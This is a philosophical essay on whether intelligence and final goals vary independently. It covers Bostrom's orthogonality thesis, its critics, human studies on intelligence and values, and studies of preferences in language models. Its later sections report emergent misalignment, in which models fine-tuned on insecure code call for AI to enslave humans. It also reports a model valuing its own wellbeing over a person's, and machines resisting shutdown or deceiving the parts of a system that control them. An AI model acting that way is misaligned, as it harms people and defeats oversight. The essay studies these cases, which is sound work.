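A patient with anorexia who consistently prefers being thin to staying alive may reason as well as her doctors do. Her skill at reasoning and the end she pursues seem to be separate. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar claim, called the orthogonality thesis, about possible minds in general, including those not yet built. Robert Miles supports the thesis with the example of the stamp collector.

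### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom claims that an agent could have nearly any combination of intelligence level and final goal. A superintelligent machine, one far better at thinking than any human, might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves out wisdom and moral insight.

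He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to guide an agent's decisions before we can say the agent has it, which may take some intelligence. And a mind that can rewrite itself and badly wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone gives the thesis some support. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about goodness without acquiring a new goal. But Bostrom does not rely on this view. Even if believing something to be good always gives an agent some motivation to do it, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides that motivation, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming such a belief. It might even work so differently from a human brain that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

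Bostrom says he doesn't need to take a stand on whether Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, as long as we grant that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. The man may be excellent at predicting how different operations will feel and at arranging the one he prefers. If Parfit is right, the man is insensitive to certain reasons, but Bostrom does not count sensitivity to those reasons as part of intelligence. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it needs to understand them.

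The thesis is therefore much weaker than Robert Miles's claim that there is nothing to judge a terminal goal against, and Parfit could accept it. Some goals might still make an agent worse at planning, so the thesis isn't trivial, even though Bostrom defines intelligence without mentioning any particular goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference website about AI alignment, describes how the strong form of the thesis could be false. A machine could perhaps stay devoted to paperclips only if a mental defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and the defect also made it less intelligent.

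### Cubes made for pay

In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask us to imagine someone who has to sell large numbers of tiny titanium cubes to feed his family. He will work out how to make them efficiently, and even if the work bores him, he will keep going unless he finds something else that pays as well. Another mind could do the same calculations but make the cubes for their own sake.

The most doubtful premise is that the skill would survive without the motives that came with it. The cube seller may be good at his job partly because he is curious, wants his colleagues to respect him, and has learned how the world works through a lifetime of caring about many things. Arbital answers that a machine needs no separate love of science to do science well. If curiosity leads to more paperclips, a machine that wants paperclips can see this as well as we can, and will investigate whatever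 a curious person would.

This is a good answer for a machine that already knows a great deal, but a machine that is still learning has to choose what to look into before it knows what will be useful. It might learn badly if it cared about only one thing. The example of the cube seller can't settle this, because he learned most of what he knows before he thought about cubes.

Arbital's article explains why the argument that a brilliant mind could have any goal doesn't also show that such a mind could believe 2 + 2 = 5. Someone who gets sums wrong will make worse predictions and so worse plans, whereas a preference for paperclips need not make any prediction worse.

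### Armstrong's three steps

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that describing them would take five planets' worth of material. He then argues in three steps, moving from agents that could exist in theory to machines that people might build.

1. **Theoretical agents.** AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal we give it. Nobody could build it, because no computer could carry out its calculations. But Armstrong imagines asking such an agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G. Anyone who thinks that no efficient machine could have goal G must say that even this designer would fail. They must also say that a human society would fail if it badly wanted such a machine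 and had a million years to build it.
2. **Human-level machines.** Some designs contain a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and a programmer could replace one rule with another. For other designs, Armstrong starts from the great variety of human goals, which a machine could copy, and then extends it. A person with a gun to his head will pursue almost any aim without becoming less intelligent. A program could contain both the victim and the gunman, with one part checking progress towards the goal and punishing the other part for failure.
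3. **Superintelligent machines.** People who feared that their machine would abandon its goal as it became more intelligent would try to prevent this. If all superintelligent machines end up with the same few goals, these efforts must always fail. Armstrong adds that we could attach a less intelligent machine that wants G to an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions. The machine would ask which action best achieves G and then take it.

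The first step makes denying the thesis sound bold but doesn't refute the denial, because if no efficient machine with goal G is possible, even an ideal designer will fail to find one. In the second step, the threatened part of the program still wants only to survive, so it has a motive to deceive the part that threatens it. Armstrong thinks that if the threatened part were anything like a human, it would soon adopt the goal as its own.

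Armstrong himself says the thesis seems most vulnerable at the third step. People would probably reach superintelligence through a long process, perhaps with each machine designing the next, and that process might never produce machines with certain goals. His argument about the oracle assumes that we could build a superintelligent system whose abilities serve whoever asks the questions. If a system can become that capable only by acquiring goals of its own, it might slant its answers to suit them.

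### The two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and his co-author Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for fearing AI is ambiguous. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out the case as they understand it:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
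3. So superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

Müller and Cannon say that the first premise concerns general intelligence, which includes every important human cognitive ability. The second concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. Humans can reason about ethics and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, so a machine that surpassed them at everything would be better at this too. Müller and Cannon expect it to realise that killing everybody to make paperclips is wrong, and to change its goal.

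Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine that wants to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily imagine it reasoning that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but they don't imagine it reasoning that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose the machine could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

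Häggström replies that the machine can consider the third thought, but its conclusion will depend on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same, and an intelligent machine will not falsely believe otherwise. If "bad" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the machine may well agree that killing everyone is bad, but it will carry on because it cares about Go and not about suffering.

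Häggström says much the same about reflecting on goals. If a machine that wants paperclips considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its present goal. His exception is a case where the machine meets a more powerful one, which threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the weaker machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The weaker machine will then rewrite its own goal, because doing so results in more paperclips.

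The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier".

Häggström admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend. The answer would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them had to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true and calls them a "Tall Order". Even if all three were true, humans might not be safe. If morality requires maximizing pleasure, a moral superintelligence might replace us with something that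 produces more pleasure per kilogram.

Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its ends. To conclude that it would improve them, they also need to show that reflection gives it a standard it did not already have. Häggström's reply assumes that the machine's goal is precise from the start, and the philosopher Steve Petersen doubts that a superintelligence would have such a goal.

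### A goal that the machine has to learn

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that "maximise the number of paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. Nobody could program in answers to all such questions beforehand, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

Petersen thinks a machine could learn a final goal the way people make vague ends more specific, by looking for coherence among all their aims and beliefs. The objection is that if a machine corrects its goal by some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers with the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value warmth and cheer more than money. We could say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and has found a better means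 to it, but happiness is such a vague end that working out what it consists of is hardly different from choosing a new end. In Petersen's account, coherence guides this process without being a further goal.

Petersen then argues that coherence would lead the machine to ethics. A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves, unlike Parfit's man, who on Monday plots against the person he will be on Tuesday. Because software can be copied and divided, a machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its aims. Petersen thinks it would see no sharp line between itself and its predecessors either, including the people who designed it. They wanted paperclips that someone could use, so the machine would not turn all the people and paper into paperclips. The designers' aims are connected with those of other people, so the machine would end up trying to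 reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

The inference that a machine that understands its designers' aims will share them seems weak. A translator may study a politician's intentions closely to get a speech right without adopting his politics. Similarly, a machine might consult its designers only to find out what they meant by "paperclip". Coherence does not obviously favour kindness either. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

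Petersen also concedes that his argument may not apply to a simple goal, such as making paperclips of one exact alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. But he is right that if a final goal starts out vague, Häggström can't assume that the machine already has a fixed standard by which to reject every change to it.

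### Understanding morality without caring about it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a reply to Müller and Cannon, Dung points out that moral understanding differs from moral motivation. Like the stamp collector, a superintelligence might understand ethics perfectly, and even write excellent papers on it, without wanting to act on it.

Moral internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If internalism is true, and there are objective moral truths that a superintelligence would know, then the superintelligence seems guaranteed to be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

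Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and does not predict how any mind will behave. Internalists know that some people talk expertly about right and wrong but are completely unmoved by it. They usually say that such people do not really make moral judgements, perhaps because they don't fully mean the words they use. Internalists can say the same of a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, though Dung remarks that this is "not comforting".

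His reply succeeds against internalism as most of its supporters understand it. A stronger version holds that moral truths would motivate any mind that understood them, however alien. This version contradicts the orthogonality thesis, but its supporters still have to explain what would go wrong in a machine that could predict every human moral judgement and didn't care about them.

Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, a machine that learned to think very well would probably learn to be moral too. Dung replies, as he did to Müller and Cannon, that a machine with excellent moral abilities might not want to use them to decide what to do. He says a critic can undermine the orthogonality thesis only by showing that certain abilities require certain goals.

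Reinforcement learning makes Dung doubt that they do. In this training method, a system learns to get a high score from a reward function, and nearly any reward function will work, even a silly one. Systems trained on video games have collected points by going round in circles forever instead of playing as their designers intended. Dung takes this as some evidence that skill and goals are independent in present AI systems. But he leaves open whether such a wide choice of rewards could train a system to handle all the complicated tasks that a superintelligence could. Brilliant play at one video game doesn't settle this, and the cube argument left much the same question open.

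### Possible minds and likely minds

The arguments for the thesis, even if they all succeed, show only that intelligent machines with strange goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the common slide from this claim to stronger ones. It distinguishes three claims: that unfriendly AI is possible, that there is a substantial chance of it, and that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. If they are independent, and only a tiny fraction of goals are compatible with human survival, a friendly AI would be an extraordinary coincidence.

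The word "orthogonal" may add to the confusion, because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". In a small informal poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies at most an extremely weak relationship between intelligence and goals. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible.

An example shows how far apart these claims are. Suppose there are a million possible goals, and humans could live safely with a machine that had any one of ten of them. If a machine gets its goal at random, the chance that humans will be safe is:

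10 / 1,000,000 = 0.001%

If its developers aim for one of those ten and succeed half the time, the chance is 50 per cent. The orthogonality thesis is true in both cases.

The post quotes Miles asking why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason to think our sample will land there. It gives several such reasons. One is that developers do not want to die and will choose designs accordingly. Others are that the easiest way to build an intelligent machine might be to copy a human brain, and that a machine might need some social feeling of its own to understand social behaviour well. None of these guarantees a good result, and developers may fail however hard they try.

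Defenders of the thesis replied under the post that the thesis is only one part of the case for worrying about AI. It is a response to people who assume that any sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind. Other arguments are needed to show that kindness is hard to achieve, such as the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom had already warned that a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible without being easy to build, and Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the thesis does not imply anything about which goals are easy to give a machine.

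### Whether competition favours certain goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but denies that competition would leave one in charge. It draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thought that intelligence tends towards more intelligence. According to the essay, machines that value intelligence for its own sake would probably outcompete the rest, and would probably not be kind to humans.

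According to the essay, a simple goal such as making paperclips creates extra work for a machine. As its understanding of physics changes, the machine has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip, and it has to resist improvements to itself that would weaken its attachment to paperclips. Rivals whose only goal is to become more capable avoid this work. The author also thinks human history shows goals broadening as intelligence grows. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and they went on to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

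Arbital's article gives a reason to doubt that wanting paperclips would put a machine at a large disadvantage. Suppose two machines can each double their resources every year, but one first spends a tenth of what it has on paperclips each year. After 20 years, it has only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of its rival's resources. A more patient machine would foresee this and make no paperclips until it had won, so until then it would grow exactly as fast as a machine that valued growth for its own sake.

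The essay's author accepts that a paperclip maximiser could behave like this for a while but doubts that its goal would survive repeated changes to its own design. Arbital replies that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would expect it to lead to murders, and that a paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to be changed into a machine that valued intelligence. The maximiser would therefore have a reason to protect its goal but not necessarily the skill to do so, and an early, clumsy one might lose its goal by accident. A machine that valued intelligence would face a similar problem, because it would have to keep deciding what counts as intelligence as its understanding changed, much as a paperclip maximiser has to decide what counts as a paperclip.

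One commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence, arguing that ants are enormously successful because they suit their surroundings, and that vast numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could easily change their environment faster than they could adapt.

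The author thinks the most important objection is that a machine with a dull goal might take control of the world before competition could eliminate it, and replies that keeping control would take continual intelligence. That seems right, but a machine can need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. The author would reconsider if increasingly capable AI models kept exactly the goals they were trained on while their understanding of the world changed.

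### Values learned together with knowledge

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His argument starts with living things, which have values because they must keep themselves alive. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Its sense of taste prevents a mistake that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animals that made it. Evolution has given animals many such mechanisms, which save them from having to consider every possible action.

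Without such guidance, a thinking system faces what AI researchers call the frame problem, because it has far too many possibilities to examine. If each word of a 500-word answer can be any of 10,000 words, the number of possible answers is:

10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

No computer could score every possibility. A language model avoids the problem by learning from human writing which words are likely to come next, and this depends partly on the writers' values. Heylighen says that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that these models do not separate knowledge from values, and that a machine devoted to a single goal would lose this guidance and face an impossible search.

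Even if he is right about language models, the thesis could still be true. Arbital's article presents it as a claim about the whole range of possible designs, and accepts that a particular design may suit only some goals. Heylighen's claim about machines with a single goal challenges the thesis more directly, but it seems too strong. A chess program can play very well without examining every possible game, because it can estimate which positions are promising. A paperclip maximiser could likewise use what it had learned from people about which plans tend to work, without sharing their values.

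His account of language models also allows for bad behaviour. He says what counts as plausible for a model depends on the prompt, so a model that can write a kind character's speech can presumably write a cruel one's too. Dung notes that companies train commercial language models further with reinforcement learning, so human writing is not the only influence on how the models behave.

### Human ends again

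People can accept the orthogonality thesis and still criticise one another's ends. Almost any degree of physical strength can go with almost any degree of honesty, but dishonesty is still a fault. Similarly, a clever man can devote his life to something pointless, but that doesn't show he is right to. Parfit could agree that such a man is intelligent and still call him irrational.

A Humean can criticise the man by appealing to other things he cares about. Dung suggests that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems but not in humans, because the process that gives many AI systems their goals is separate from their reasoning. People often change what they want after thinking about it. Häggström regards this as a sign that people are confused about their final goals and so try one way of life after another, while Petersen thinks they can make real progress in working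 out their ends. On either view, a critic has something to appeal to. Suppose a man has given up his family for his stamps, and his brother tells him that his daughter no longer asks when he is coming home. If this upsets him, he already cared about her.

He may also care about what sort of person he is. Bostrom mentions that an agent could have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts from compassion. A man with that goal has a reason to change when his brother points out how cold he has become.

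A machine whose only goal is to make titanium cubes could predict exactly how the daughter felt, but the prediction would change its actions only if it affected the number of cubes. In the dialogue by Yudkowsky and Soares, one of the birds hopes that aliens who could redesign their own minds would give themselves a sense of humour, because it would take so little effort. The other bird replies that they might well add new goals, but would have no reason to choose that one. A Humean and Parfit should both expect the machine to keep making cubes, though the Humean would say that it, too, has no reason to care about the daughter, and Parfit might say that it has a reason but cannot respond to it.

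## Whether intelligence and values go together in people and in language models

People who doubt the orthogonality thesis often point to minds they can observe, since nobody has observed a machine that cares only about titanium cubes. For example, more intelligent people commit fewer crimes. Intelligence might improve what people want, or it might only help them get what nearly everyone wants without breaking the law.

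### Crime and psychopathy

*Research Review*, an assessment of a leading theory of antisocial behaviour, describes low IQ among delinquents as one of the most robust findings in criminology. Early work found that delinquents scored an average of 8 points below other young people. Children whose antisocial behaviour started early and persisted scored 17 points below non-delinquents. Those who offended only as teenagers scored just 1 point below, which suggests that wanting to commit crimes for a few years doesn't require a low IQ.

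The larger gap need not reflect different ends either. Suppose two men both want money and respect. One can get them as an accountant, while the other failed at school and can earn more from burglary than from any job open to him. The accountant can also better foresee how prison would harm him and, if he did steal, might be harder to catch. Their criminal records would differ even if they valued the same things.

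Psychopathy is a better test, because psychologists define it partly by a lack of concern for other people. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who described the condition in 1941, listed good intelligence among its features. Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, combined many studies to check whether psychopaths are in fact unusually clever. They also looked at three related diagnoses:

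| Trait or disorder | Correlation with intelligence | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −0.07 | 27,094 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | −0.13 | 2,151 |
| Conduct disorder | −0.11 | 23,171 |
| Oppositional defiant disorder | +0.06 | 10,362 |

These correlations are tiny. Intelligence and psychopathy have about half of one per cent of their variation in common, a figure found by squaring the correlation. People who score 15 IQ points above average would, on average, score only 0.07 standard deviations below average on psychopathy.

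*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful link between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism. It did find a small negative correlation between intelligence and the impulsive and antisocial habits in psychopathy (Factor 2), as distinct from coldness and manipulation (Factor 1). So intelligence may have more to do with whether people act rashly than with whether they care about others. In some smaller studies cited by Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues, however, verbally able people scored higher on the manipulative side of psychopathy but lower on emotional coldness.

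### Political attitudes

*The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) reports larger correlations. Cognitive ability correlated at −0.20 with right-wing attitudes in 67 studies of 84,017 people, and at −0.19 with prejudice in 23 studies of 27,011 people. "Right-wing" here mainly means authoritarianism, dogmatism and attachment to tradition. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.20 means that about 56 per cent of people in the lower half for cognitive ability would be in the more right-wing half, compared with 44 per cent of those in the upper half.

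One explanation Onraet and colleagues discuss is that people who find complicated social information hard to process prefer views that make society seem simple and orderly. If so, they may want the same understanding and security as everybody else but look for them in different views.

*Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* (Jedinger and Burger, 2021) combined 20 results from 46,426 people and found a slight positive correlation, averaging 0.07, between cognitive ability and economic conservatism, though the results varied enormously. Its survey analysis suggested that two effects partly cancel out, because abler people earn more, which makes them more economically conservative, but also have less need for certainty, which makes them less so. A rich person who opposes high taxes and a poor person who supports them may share the goal of having more money.

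The link between intelligence and prejudice may depend on which groups researchers ask about. *Intelligence and Prejudice* discusses Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford's study of 5,914 people in the United States and concludes that intelligent people are just as prejudiced as others, but towards different groups.

Education could also explain some of the link with politics. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) describes a study that found no association between intelligence and progressive attitudes at age 17. Perhaps clever teenagers pick up these views at university. But Jedinger and Burger cite a large British study in which children's intelligence predicted how conservative they were as adults, even after the researchers controlled for education and social status, so university may not be the whole explanation.

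### What people say they value

Anglim and Marty (2025), in *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, come closest to measuring ends themselves. They used Schwartz's questionnaire with 15,552 Australian adults applying for jobs. People with higher general intelligence put more weight on self-direction, benevolence and concern for everyone, and less on security, tradition and conformity. The link was stronger for verbal ability than for abstract reasoning, which may mean that reading and schooling contribute to it. The applicants also had a reason to look good. If employers like kindness and independence, more intelligent applicants may have been better at guessing this.

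British research seems to show the opposite. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, asked 1,320 people across two studies about the concerns in Moral Foundations Theory. More intelligent people scored lower on loyalty, authority and purity, as the political research would suggest, but also on care and equality. The estimated effects were −0.24 and −0.25 for the group of concerns that includes loyalty, and −0.19 and −0.18 for the group that includes care.

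The two findings may be compatible, because researchers usually score Schwartz's values relative to each person's average rating. Suppose a woman rates benevolence at 4 and tradition at 2, while a man rates both at 5. He endorses benevolence more strongly, but she gives it a higher priority, because her rating is one point above her average and his equals his average. Intelligent people might likewise agree less strongly with moral statements in general and still rank kindness higher than others do.

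Intelligent people also do not seem to favour one particular moral theory. In three studies with 675 participants, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of −0.02 between intelligence and willingness to sacrifice one person to save several. However, *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* found that members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, scored higher than comparison groups on honesty and humility. People who join Mensa may not be typical of intelligent people.

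Intelligence therefore seems modestly related to how people rank their values, but none of these studies found that clever people have a different set of basic motives.

### Whether the human evidence applies to machines

In online debates about the orthogonality thesis, some people argue that its defenders have ignored criminology. They say that if smarter people are less violent, but intelligence has no tendency to improve a machine's goals, the difference needs an explanation.

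Defenders reply that the thesis concerns which minds are possible, so a weak correlation in one species doesn't affect it. One defender argues by analogy that although large rockets blow up less often than small ones, nobody should conclude that a rocket a hundred times bigger than the Saturn V Moon rocket would be safe without testing. A critic answers that large rockets are safer because they are expensive and people therefore test them more carefully. We don't seem to have a similar explanation for the correlation between intelligence and values in people.

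There are at least two plausible explanations for any link between intelligence and good behavior in people. Clever people can usually get what they want legally, so they have less to gain from crime. And someone who thinks carefully may drop a tribal hatred that rested on false beliefs, leaving motives they share with other people, such as sympathy. Neither process would make a machine kind unless it already had something like sympathy.

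Bostrom acknowledges that a mind can also be too simple to have some goals. Nobody can want to prove Fermat's Last Theorem without some idea of what it says.

The human evidence counts against the view that intelligence and values are uncorrelated in every population. It may also have some bearing on machines that learn from people, such as language models.

### How researchers elicited preferences from language models

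In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to reply "A" or "B" for the event it would prefer. The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model might favour whichever came first.

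They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Their method gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², that allows for inconsistent replies. The probability that a model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. Preferences are more coherent when one set of utilities more accurately predicts choices that the researchers did not use to calculate it.

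Coherence rose with capability, which the researchers measured with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. More capable models gave more decisive answers and had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices between each pair of three outcomes would be circular a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models' preferences were circular less than 1 per cent of the time.

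Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as means. They wrote 20 scenarios in which either of two situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. Suppose the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, and the first situation has a 70 per cent chance of leading to the good ending and the second a 20 per cent chance. Someone who cares only about the endings should value the situations at 7 and 2. The utilities of more capable models fitted this pattern better, but the fit disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

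More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learn from overlapping text. If so, models would become more alike as they learned that text better, whether or not its values were correct, and their growing similarity would not show that intelligence leads to the right values.

The preferences themselves also make moral discovery an unlikely explanation. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Other results were more reassuring. For instance, most of the larger models gave low rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power through physical force. To find out whether capability itself makes values converge, researchers would have to train equally capable models on very different texts.

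### What the choices measure

The coherence seems to be real. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same method on seven newer models, with separate tests for religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent in every test. But the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap". A man might always say in surveys that he would rather save whales than own a car, yet never donate any money to save them. His answers would be coherent, but we wouldn't learn much from them about what he wants.

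Mazeika and colleagues tried to address this with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, which is well above chance when there are many options. But these answers are still only statements about what a model would do.

The method can also make unstable answers look like indifference. If a model always answers "A" and the outcomes are shown in both orders, it picks each outcome half the time. The method then scores the outcomes as equally good, although the model was responding to the letter.

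*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate, in numbers, what a person would want. If a model estimates that a shopper would pay $30 for one lamp and $20 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to exchange the cheaper lamp for the more expensive one. No single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. This doesn't contradict *Utility Engineering*, since the judgements were about somebody else's preferences, and a model can rank the lamps consistently while getting the amounts wrong. But it does show that a model can be coherent on one kind of question and incoherent on another.

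### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Experiments that retrain a model give more direct evidence on whether skill and values can vary separately. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. Afterwards the model behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, and some of its answers called for AI to enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to human interests, compared with none from the original model. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

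Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The effect apparently came from the assistant harming someone who trusted it, rather than from the flaws in the code.

Later researchers have found similar effects with other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medicine, finance or sports with 168 prompts on other topics. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively.

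Models can learn the narrow task almost as well without becoming misaligned, at least on the tasks in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). The paper found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open-source models. The models mastered their tasks before the misalignment developed, and in most cases stopping the training early avoided it while keeping more than 90 per cent of the task performance. For commercial models whose training outsiders can't stop partway, a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance.

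Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a correlation of 0.67 between model size and severity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship across eight models and 13 training datasets, but each model was trained only once on each dataset, so chance may have affected the results.

It is also unclear how much of the change is moral. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, describes models fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic preferences. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment, and answers counted as misaligned if they scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. Of 918 coherent answers, 54 were misaligned, or 5.9 per cent. An earlier study had found 4 per cent after training on deliberately bad code.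 Some misaligned answers may therefore come from disturbing a model's earlier training in almost any way. That seems less likely to explain rates near 30 per cent, although those came from different prompts and a different test.

One explanation for the broad effect is that models learn from human writing which kinds of behaviour go together. A programmer who secretly sabotages his customers' software is probably dishonest about other things, so training a model to act like him in one respect might make it act like him in others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some support, because a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The explanation also fits Heylighen's claim that language models learn knowledge and values together.

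But the change is uneven, not a complete switch from good to evil. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that models with similar overall rates of misaligned behaviour could behave badly in different ways, and that a model with a low overall rate could still have changed a lot in one kind of behaviour.

### Neither inside nor outside the human group

A theory that judges ends by what members of a species share is hard to apply to language models. The argument for the psychological unity of humankind depends on genes and sexual reproduction, and language models have neither. Foot's standard doesn't obviously apply either, since a model has no natural way of living to depart from. Judging a chatbot by whether it does what its developers built it to do would make an honest chatbot defective if it had been built to swindle pensioners.

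Yet language models have learned from a vast amount of text in which people argue, complain, comfort each other and explain what they want. Robert Miles observed that someone telling a friend to put on a coat needn't mention staying warm. A user asking a chatbot what to wear needn't mention it either, and will usually get a sensible answer. So a system can pick up unstated human ends without being human.

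Dung's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation applies here too. A swindler who wants a widow's savings could console her as well as a friend would, so a chatbot that writes her a comforting letter shows only that it can tell what would comfort her.

Researchers could try to separate a misaligned model's moral understanding from its behaviour by asking it to judge its own advice by ordinary moral standards. If it accurately described the advice as harmful but went on giving it, the training would have changed its behaviour and left its grasp of the moral concept intact. If it now called the advice kind, its use of the concept would have changed too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* measured how likely a model was to produce a fixed bad answer compared with a good one. In nine of ten test pairs, the narrow training made the bad answer relatively more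 likely. This shows a change in what the models tend to say, but not whether they can still recognise bad answers as bad.

Arguing with a model also doesn't settle whether intelligence and values go together. If someone persuades a man that he has been cold to his daughter, he may treat her differently for years. But a chatbot may agree that its advice was cruel and then give the same advice in its next conversation, unless it remembers the first one or its developers retrain it. The model can also play a saint or a tyrant when a user asks, so it is hard to say whose ends an argument would have to change.

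Bob and Sally, who disagree about abortion, assume they are asking the same moral question until somebody proves otherwise. Users can reasonably assume less about a language model. It has probably learned from people what "cruel" means, but users would need separate evidence that it cares whether anything is cruel.

### What this evidence can show about orthogonality

Some clever people care little about others, so callousness is compatible with human levels of intelligence. That doesn't show that such intelligence is compatible with every goal, and psychopaths still want many of the same things as everyone else.

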